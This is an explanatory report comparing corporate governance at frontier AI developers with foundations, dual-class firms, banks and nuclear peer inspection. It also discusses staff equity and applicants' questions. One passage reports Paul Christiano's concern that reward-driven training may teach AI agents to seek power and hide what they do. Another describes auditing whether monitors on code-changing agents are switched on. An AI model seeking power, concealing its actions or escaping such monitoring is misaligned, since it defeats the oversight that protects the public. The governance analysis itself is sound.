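Judging by the job seems better than judging by the company alone. A security engineer who makes a dangerous model harder to steal is useful even at a careless developer, while a salesperson there mainly helps the company grow. But jobs change, and 80,000 Hours had heard of companies encouraging people who applied for safety work to try for other roles.

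#### Should safety staff own shares?

In the comments on a copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked Carlsmith why he would accept shares. The reader argued that someone who helps decide whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that it isn't.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He planned to accept the shares at first and reconsider as he learned more about the job. He wanted money for donations, his family, his security and the freedom to choose later work. Anthropic matches some employees' donations of shares, at three to one for some early staff, so refusing shares could cost charities more than it cost the employee.

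Another Anthropic employee said that the value of his shares hardly affected his judgement, and that his friends, status and stable job probably biased him more. A reader replied that people do not notice everything that influences them. Both claims are plausible, and an employee who gave up the shares would still face the other pressures. Shares can even help an employee argue internally for delaying a release, because someone who would lose money from the delay is harder to dismiss. But the public cannot see that argument and has to guess how much the money mattered.

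### Why did Paul Christiano join OpenAI's board?

Christiano joined OpenAI's board because he thinks the situation is bad. He estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and called these numbers rough expressions of his beliefs. He said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

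Christiano worries about what could happen once AI systems can do all of AI research, which he thinks could be several months or several years away. Within six months of that point, the field might advance its methods more than it has since researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, nearly a decade ago. Developers currently train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which might teach the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. Christiano thinks recent incidents make this more than a theoretical possibility.

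He believes only national and international coordination can reduce the risk enough. Until then, he thinks a single developer can do a lot by strengthening its safeguards, slowing down when necessary and sharing its evidence about the danger. He hopes to help OpenAI do this through the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

An engineer who shares Christiano's fears could not simply copy his reasoning, because Christiano has a vote on the OpenAI Foundation's board and sits on a committee that can halt a release. Most new employees have neither a board vote nor a committee seat, and much of their work improves the company's products.

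Christiano also wrote that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, a published count of the releases that the SSC had delayed or changed would be evidence that OpenAI is safe, but his decision to join and his opinion of his colleagues are not.

Results are a good standard for judging a company, but they can mislead. A careless company that has been lucky can have the same record as a careful one, and a company that quietly prevents an accident gets no credit for it. Outsiders therefore need to see how a company reached its decisions as well as how they turned out.

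### What is a former employee's silence worth?

An applicant may notice that someone left a company and never criticised it. That silence is more reassuring if the person was free to speak, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose the applicant starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the company is badly run. A person who leaves has a 40% chance of speaking out if the company is badly run and a 2% chance if it is well run. If one person leaves each of 100 badly run companies and 100 well-run ones, 60 people from the badly run companies and 98 from the well-run ones stay silent. Of these 158 silent people, 60 left a badly run company, so the silence lowers the applicant's estimate from 50% to about 38%.

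Next suppose that the badly run companies make people sign gag agreements, and only 5% of those who leave speak out. Then 95 people from the badly run companies stay silent, along with the same 98 from the well-run ones. After one silent departure, the applicant's estimate that the company is badly run is 95 out of 193, or about 49%, so she has learned almost nothing from the silence.

The difference grows if several people leave and each decides independently whether to speak. The last column is for an applicant who thinks there is a 50% chance of a gag.

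| | No gag | Gag | Applicant doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person leaves silently | 38% | 49% | 44% |
| Five people leave silently | 8% | 46% | 32% |

Five employees leaving without publicly criticizing the company would be very reassuring to an applicant who knew that no agreement barred them from speaking, but only mildly reassuring to one who didn't know. People who applied to OpenAI before its exit agreements became public in May 2024 probably took former employees' silence as a better sign than it was, though such silence is more reassuring now.

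If someone speaks out and there is no gag, the applicant's estimate that the company is badly run rises to about 95%, because 40 of the 42 people who speak out come from badly run companies. This depends heavily on the assumption that only 2% of people leaving well-run companies speak out. If 20% of them gave public warnings, perhaps because they feared the whole industry, the estimate would rise only to 67%.

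Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is closer to this second case, since his warning was about the whole industry. How much a former employee could have seen also matters. The headline on Huamani's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) refers to what Coxon saw in three years at Anthropic, but he worked there for only the last four months of that period.

### What should an applicant ask?

A question is useful if a badly run company would struggle to give the same answer as a well-run one. "Do you take safety seriously?" fails this test. The questions below are better because their answers are specific and applicants can check many of them.

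| Question | What a clear, favourable answer would show | What an evasive or unfavourable answer would show |
|---|---|---|
| May I read your standard exit and severance agreements before I accept? | If they contain no gag, former employees' silence means something | The applicant should give their silence little weight |
| Which safety commitment did you last weaken, and how did you tell staff? | The company admits its reversals | Staff may have to find the next change themselves |
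| Who besides the chief executive can stop the work I would do, and have they ever done it? | Someone has a power that works in practice | The company relies on one person's judgement |
| What evidence would make you stop developing a model? | Staff could tell if the company ignored its own conditions | Leaders will decide at the time, under pressure |
| May I see what you have sent legislators about safety bills? | The applicant can compare its lobbying with its recruiting | Its public position may differ from its private one |
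| Can a manager move me to other work without my consent? | A safety job is likely to remain one | The applicant should judge the whole company, not just the job |
| What can I publish without permission? | Joining need not end her public criticism | Her later silence may not mean that she agrees |
| What would I lose if I left after a year? | She could afford to resign over a disagreement | Money may keep her there after she has lost confidence |

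Some refusals to answer are reasonable. A company can't tell an applicant about an unreleased model, and it may have good reasons not to describe a dispute over a particular release. The questions about exit agreements, publishing and shares concern the applicant's own contract, so a refusal to answer those is more worrying.

Carlsmith settled his publishing terms before he started. Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there, but he can write about AI more generally as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He said that being unable to do the public writing he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. Someone less well known may not get the same terms, but can still ask for them in writing.

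Applicants should not expect a precise answer about when a company would stop. In the same interview, Karnofsky, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, said he would not set a capability threshold. He would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend largely on whether a pause would persuade governments or competitors to act. This is a thoughtful answer, but an employee could rarely prove that a company had broken such a rule, because it depends on a political judgement that only the leaders would make.

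Current staff are useful but unrepresentative sources, since people who lost confidence in the company are more likely to have left. 80,000 Hours suggests giving more weight to costly actions, such as large expenditures, than to what employees believe. An applicant could also ask to speak to someone who left recently, or to someone who argued against a release and lost. The second person can say, without revealing anything about the model, whether the decision-makers heard their objection and whether raising it hurt their career.

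One Anthropic employee who defended the company against the critic said he had written down what would make him resign in protest. New employees could do this before their first day, while they have no shares to lose and few friends at the company. An entry might read, "I will leave if the company drops a safety commitment without announcing it." 80,000 Hours also advises people to keep enough savings to quit and to stay close to friends whose income doesn't depend on the company. Without those, an employee may find reasons to reinterpret the list rather than resign.

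## How do these arrangements compare with corporate governance elsewhere?

Frontier AI developers have relied most on the kinds of governance with the least evidence behind them. Only one company outside AI seems to have let self-appointed guardians overrule its investors, and that arrangement ended badly. Foundation ownership and founder control have much longer records, but researchers have mostly measured their effects on profits and survival, not on public safety. The most relevant lessons about controlling danger come from banks and nuclear plants, whose methods AI developers have only partly adopted.

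### How Ben & Jerry's lost its guardians

When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to share power with an independent board. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes an 11-seat board on which Unilever filled two seats and the nine independent directors chose their own successors. The board was primarily responsible for Ben & Jerry's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever ran the ice cream maker's finances and operations and appointed its chief executive.

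For about 20 years, Unilever and the board settled their disputes in private. The board says Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after the directors objected.

In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank, and in May 2021 it concluded that any sales in the West Bank were inconsistent with the brand's integrity. In July 2021 the company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Israeli law forbids companies from discriminating between customers by location, so leaving the West Bank probably meant leaving Israel too. The chief executive added a promise to the announcement that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not agreed to this and publicly disowned it.

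At least six American states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit with the licensee by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors had wanted to end those sales, but their decision left the licensee with stronger rights than before.

Ben & Jerry's independent board sued Unilever twice. In late 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit on the independent directors, which disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two colleagues. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two corporate appointees. Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that Magnum said the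 changes were consistent with the merger agreement and ordinary corporate governance.

Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge dismissed much of the second lawsuit. According to Axadle's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Claiming Unilever Silenced Its Social Activism*, he held that the merger agreement did not entitle the directors to sue on the company's behalf, but that they could contest the new eligibility rules. The directors had extensive formal rights but limited means of enforcing them. The OpenAI Foundation is better placed because it holds its controlling shares itself and California's attorney general can go to court over the restructuring agreement.

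### Did the guardians do too much, or have too little power?

Most critics of mission guardians expect them to do too little, because investors, founders and staff with shares will pressure them into giving way. Fried and Reiter worry that guardians may also do too much. Guardians who answer only to themselves can harm investors and defeat their own mission at the same time, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

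Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. Investors nearly lost everything, Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Researchers they describe as among the most safety-minded, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, later left to start competing companies. OpenAI may have become less safe as a result, though nobody knows what it would have done if the board had not dismissed Altman.

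*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review commentary on the Ben & Jerry's case, instead blames a structure that exposed the company's mission to a parent with different motives and too few restraints. Both readings fit the facts. The directors started a fight they could not win because Unilever controlled the chief executive and the assets. Directors with more control might have acted just as rashly, but they might also have got what they wanted.

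The cost to investors is uncertain too. Fried and Reiter say Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value within a very short period, while Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever also released disappointing results at the time, so the boycott explains only part of the fall. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

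#### Why they think OpenAI is more exposed than Anthropic

OpenAI's investors cannot remove the Foundation. According to Fried and Reiter, holders of two thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the company's directors in 12 months, but the Foundation chooses the replacements.

Fried and Reiter do not expect another crisis soon. The new directors presumably got their seats partly because people expected them to act differently from the old ones. Competitors have caught up, so holding OpenAI back would protect the public less, and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. Fried and Reiter are more concerned about the next 20 years. Nobody who set up the Ben & Jerry's board in 2000 could have predicted what its members would care about in 2021.

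They considered Anthropic safer for investors because a large enough supermajority of stockholders could end its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which they called a "kill switch". Fried told Gioino that the trustees would probably back down if investors strongly objected. Anthropic's charter at the time also allowed some matters to require the approval of 61% of directors or of one particular director. The Trust's directors held four of the seven seats, or 57%, so they could not decide those matters alone.

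One objection is that trustees offer little protection against investors who can remove them. Fried and Reiter accept that this power makes the trustees more likely to do too little. But they expect investors not to use it if humanity is really at risk, partly for fear of public criticism or government intervention.

That assumes investors will recognise the danger. Suppose the trustees want to delay a model because of alarming evidence that most investors find weak. The investors would think the trustees were being unreasonable, and trustees who expected to lose might never raise the objection. A switch that is supposed to work only against unreasonable trustees could therefore also silence reasonable ones, in the kind of dispute Anthropic created the Trust to handle.

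#### Does the argument survive Anthropic's listing?

In May 2026, before Anthropic published its prospectus, Fried and Reiter noted that the founders might be able to block the switch, but expected a stock market listing to dilute their holdings and weaken that ability. Instead, the founders received 50.1% of general votes, which new shares cannot dilute. thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, but outside investors can no longer do so alone.

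Investors have therefore lost the protection that Fried and Reiter valued most. They also cannot remove the founders, a second group that may put the mission before profit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes the company's warning that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with investors' "short, medium or long-term financial interests".

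OpenAI probably still has a higher risk than Anthropic of a conflict like the one at Ben & Jerry's, but for different reasons. OpenAI's directors must ignore profit on safety and security issues, while Anthropic's directors never have to. Anthropic's founders also own shares worth about $140 billion at the offer price, so they would lose heavily if they wrecked the company. For the public, the main threat to the trustees' independence is now the founders rather than investors.

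### Companies owned by foundations

Foundations have long controlled some Danish companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Each company's foundation has about three quarters of the votes but owns less than a third of the shares. As at OpenAI, outside investors can own most of the company without controlling it.

Shareholders in foundation-owned companies usually want much the same as the foundation, unlike OpenAI's investors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, exists to give the company a stable base and to support medical research and other good causes, and it needs the company's dividends to do so. Bosch in Germany and the clothing company Patagonia avoid conflict with investors differently, since nobody invests in them mainly for profit. Fried and Reiter therefore think the success of foundation-owned companies should not reassure investors in OpenAI,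 whose Foundation may have to give up profit to fulfil its mission.

#### What the studies found

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that Danish foundation-owned companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than other companies. In one comparison from this research, roughly 60% of foundation-owned companies were still in business after 40 years, compared with about 10% of other companies. Earlier studies of listed Danish companies generally found that the foundation-owned ones performed at least as well financially as the others.

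The gap in survival between foundation-owned companies and others probably overstates the effect of foundation ownership. Founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, often late in life, so companies that fail in their first decade don't enter the foundation-owned group. Comparing the two groups from the day they were founded therefore favors foundation-owned companies, which had usually survived their early years before the transfer. Studies can adjust for a company's age and size, but not easily for whatever made its founder confident that it would last.

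*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), by Hansmann and Thomsen, compared Danish foundations and found that companies did better financially when their foundation kept more distance from management, for example by having fewer people who sat on both boards. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that distance makes a foundation's directors behave more like owners, who judge the managers' results instead of defending decisions they helped to make. OpenAI has done the opposite, since all nine of the company's directors also sit on the Foundation's board. The Danish study measured financial performance, but directors who approved a risky release for the company may be just as reluctant to criticise it on the Foundation's board.

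#### Foundations that used their power

In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation showed how quickly a controlling foundation can act. Novo Nordisk's shares had fallen by more than half since their peak the year before, and the foundation wanted to replace more of the company's board than the chair, Helge Lund, would accept. Lund and six other directors agreed to leave, and within a month the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, had replaced Lund. The foundation acted for commercial reasons, and employees had no cause to leave in protest. OpenAI's board had similar legal power in 2023, but staff and a business partner opposed how it used that power.

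The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects the Carlsberg Foundation's board from among its own members, whereas Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors. Having an outside body elect the trustees could make them more independent, although scholars may lack expertise in the business they oversee.

Danish authorities also supervise these foundations and must approve important changes to their charters. That resembles the attorneys general's oversight of OpenAI, and an American case shows that such officials have their own interests. In 2002 the trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company tried to sell it. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale because it might harm the local community, and the trustees called it off. Klick and Sitkoff estimated in 2008 that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion.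 The attorney general may have been right about the town, but he was protecting its residents and his own prospects more than the disadvantaged schoolchildren the trust was meant to benefit.

### What research says about founder control

Dual-class companies give some shares more votes than others, usually to keep founders in charge. Someone who controls a company but owns only 10% of it bears just a tenth of the loss from a bad decision. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) studied American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002 and found that they were worth more when insiders owned more of the business, and less when insiders had more of the votes. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) found that as the gap between insiders' votes and their ownership grew, chief executives received more pay and acquisitions turned out worse for shareholders.

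Founder control seems to be more useful early in a company's life. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste found that dual-class companies tend to be worth more than similar companies when they first list, but that the advantage disappears within roughly six to nine years. One explanation is that a founder's vision matters most at the start. Another is that only founders of unusually promising companies can persuade investors to accept less voting power, in which case the early advantage comes from the company's promise rather than its share classes.

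Many investors want special voting rights to expire after a fixed period, often seven years, but Anthropic's founders keep theirs until most of them have left.

Anthropic's gap between votes and ownership is large by the standards of this research. The founders have 50.1% of general votes, but the holdings Financial Express lists for them come to about 9% of the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters expected before the listing. The Straits Times reports that they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. If they gave away everything they pledged, they would own about 2% of the company and keep the same share of general votes.

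A mission-driven company has some reason to want this gap, because founders with less money at stake may find it easier to delay a profitable model. The studies measured shareholder returns, so they cannot show whether such founders would delay one. They do suggest that founders with little at stake become careless with other people's money. Founders might also use their freedom to pursue prestige or win a race.

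#### Seven founders instead of one

Most of the research concerns companies that one founder or family controls. At Anthropic, a majority of the continuing founders must decide how to cast the founders' block of votes, so a single founder who becomes reckless cannot use the whole block. This is an advantage over Meta and SpaceX, where nobody can outvote Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk.

According to The Straits Times, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the issue at annual meetings. Zuckerberg's votes helped him ignore those warnings. A group of founders could have ignored them too, but each would have had to persuade the others.

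The seven founders are not independent of one another, however. They left OpenAI together, two are siblings, and the other six work under Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Only founders still at the company can vote, so if the chief executive can dismiss a co-founder, he might also be able to remove an opposing vote, unless the founders' agreement prevents this. The group would be a stronger check if founders kept their votes for some time after being forced out.

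### How banks control their own risk-takers

At banks, as at AI developers, the people who create the risks also bring in the revenue and understand the product best. The Federal Reserve requires large American banking groups to have a risk committee of the board with an independent chair and at least one member experienced in managing the risks of a large company. Each group must also have a chief risk officer who reports to both that committee and the chief executive, and whose pay does not reward a favourable view of the risks.

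The evidence for these controls is fairly good. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli scored large American banking groups on the strength and independence of their risk management. Those with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better in the crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive. Banks that are already cautious may be more likely to hire strong risk officers, so the officers may not explain all of the difference.

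At OpenAI, the safety department has reported to research leadership since July 2026. A bank with a similar arrangement would have its risk officer report to the head of trading. OpenAI's aim is to let safety staff influence a model earlier. That is sensible, but a bank would normally achieve it by placing risk staff on the trading floor while keeping their reporting line separate.

Anthropic's responsible scaling officer resembles a chief risk officer, but also shares the final decision on releases with the chief executive and interprets the policy both must follow. Banks try to separate these roles because someone who has approved a decision is badly placed to check it afterwards.

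Silicon Valley Bank had a board risk committee and still failed in March 2023. It had no chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022. The Federal Reserve's review of the collapse found that when the bank's models showed too much risk from rising interest rates, managers changed the models' assumptions instead of reducing the risk. AI developers can do the same thing by redefining a capability threshold as a model approaches it. The new definition may well be better, but the board should hear from someone other than the executives who proposed it.

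Stock exchanges set in advance how far prices may fall before trading stops. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite this as a rule written in calm conditions so that nobody has to decide in a panic. Anthropic's old pledge to pause worked on the same principle. But an exchange stops every trader at once, so none loses ground to the others. Anthropic dropped its pledge mainly because it would have stopped only Anthropic.

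### Internal audit and the "three lines"

Many large companies divide responsibility for risk into three parts, which auditors call the three lines. Managers and their teams run the business and are responsible for its risks. Specialists in risk and compliance set standards and challenge the managers. Internal auditors check whether both groups do what they claim, and report to the board.

Suppose an AI developer promises to monitor every agent that can change the company's code. Engineers would build and run the monitor. A separate risk team would decide what it must detect and how quickly staff must respond. An internal auditor would choose 50 agents at random, check whether the monitor was on for each, and tell the board if it was off for three of them.

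In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, the governance researcher Jonas Schuett argues that internal auditors could find controls that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and receive reports from whistleblowers. He also notes that audits slow people down, executives can capture the auditors, and few people know enough about both AI and auditing to do the job well.

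The accounting scandal at the telecoms company WorldCom shows why auditors need a route to the board. In 2002 its head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, found billions of dollars in false accounting entries. The finance chief asked her to delay her audit, but she took her findings to the board's audit committee, which dismissed him within weeks. Ege (2015) found less misconduct at companies with more competent and independent internal auditors, though well-run companies probably also hire better auditors.

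Internal audit would also give OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which has no publicly known staff, its own source of information. Even five auditors who answered to the committee could tell it whether a safeguard works without relying on the people who built it. Unlike a visiting assessor, they would stay from one model to the next and could follow up on the company's earlier promises.

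#### What developers have adopted

Developers have adopted parts of these systems, mostly at board level. The Stelling review found nothing about internal audit in seven of twelve safety frameworks. Some of those companies have internal auditors for their accounts, but financial auditors may never examine a model. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, does not.

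| Control | Usual practice elsewhere | Closest equivalent at an AI developer | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee | Large banks must have one with an independent chair | OpenAI's SSC; Anthropic's safety and risk committee | No bank-style examiner checks the committee's work |
| Chief risk officer | Reports to the board's committee as well as the chief executive | Anthropic's responsible scaling officer | The officer also helps decide on releases |
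| Internal audit | Reports to the board and checks the other controls | Little public evidence of one that covers model safety | Directors rely on executives or visiting assessors |
| Peer inspection | Nuclear operators inspect one another's plants | OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 | They tested models, not management |

OpenAI's SSC can halt a particular release. In this respect it is stronger than most bank risk committees, which usually set limits and leave individual transactions to staff.

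### Peer inspection in nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year American nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because they realised that an accident at one plant could ruin them all. Teams that include experienced staff from other operators visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and rate the plant's performance. INPO keeps its reports confidential but shares its ratings with the industry's chief executives, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs.

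Peer inspectors know where to look for problems, and a chief executive may care more about embarrassment in front of peers than about a small fine. The typical American nuclear reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's peer-inspection body, deserves some of the credit, but the federal regulator also tightened its rules after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

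The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania showed the limits of peer pressure. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US industry's self-regulatory body, had criticised the plant's management for years without getting it to change. In 1987 the federal regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's two most senior executives left. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the sociologist Joseph Rees argued that INPO's influence depended on the regulator behind it.

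Peers can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had been growing for years, and neither INPO's visitors nor the government's inspectors had found it.

Frontier developers have tried something related to INPO's inspections only once in public, in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. The tests were useful, but an INPO-style inspection would examine the company as well as its models. For example, staff from Google DeepMind might spend two weeks at Anthropic, observing how employees respond when an AI agent misbehaves and asking whether anyone had ignored a warning.

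Competition is the main obstacle to inspections between AI developers. American electricity companies mostly served separate regions when they founded INPO, so they lost little by teaching one another. An AI researcher who inspected a competitor would learn things worth billions of dollars. To reduce this risk, developers could exclude training methods from inspections, use inspectors who had recently retired, or limit visits to security and incident response. They might also need advice on competition law, since regulators tend to be suspicious of rivals who meet to discuss release dates.

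AI developers have a motive similar to the one that led nuclear operators to create INPO. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face led to demands for tougher rules on the whole industry, including companies that had no part in it. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined 50 mechanisms of control from other fields and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. One developer could therefore invite inspectors before its competitors agreed to do the same, although peer inspection needs at least one other willing developer.

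### What listed companies must disclose, and what nobody does

Listed companies in the United States must publish a lot of information that private AI developers can keep confidential. The table shows some of the differences that matter for governance.

| Information | Listed company | Private developer |
|---|---|---|
| Audited accounts and top executives' pay | Published every year | Can stay private |
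| Deals above $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest | Published every year | Can stay private |
| Directors who missed more than a quarter of their meetings | Named every year | Can stay private |
| Dismissal of the financial auditor, with recent disagreements | Published within four business days | Can stay private |
| Removal of a safety assessor | Only if investors would need to know | Can stay private |
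| Board minutes, directors' votes and internal audit reports | Can stay private | Can stay private |

If OpenAI were a listed company, it would have to report each deal in which Altman had a material interest. He has invested in several businesses that deal with OpenAI, and former directors said he had not told them that he owned the company's startup fund. At present, the public depends on journalists and lawsuits to learn about such deals.

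The rule on auditors shows that companies must disclose far more about money than about safety. Investors would know within days if Anthropic dismissed its auditors after an argument about revenue, but the company might not have to tell anyone if it ended an embedded assessor's access after an argument about a dangerous model. Listed companies must also report how often their audit, pay and nominating committees met, but not how often a safety committee did.

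Frontier AI developers do not have to publish their safety committees' advice or their internal auditors' findings, and banks and nuclear plants keep most of this information private too. Bank examiners' ratings are confidential by law, and the public cannot read the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' reports. But examiners can read a bank's minutes and internal audit reports whenever they choose, while no American official has a comparable ongoing right to read a frontier AI developer's records.
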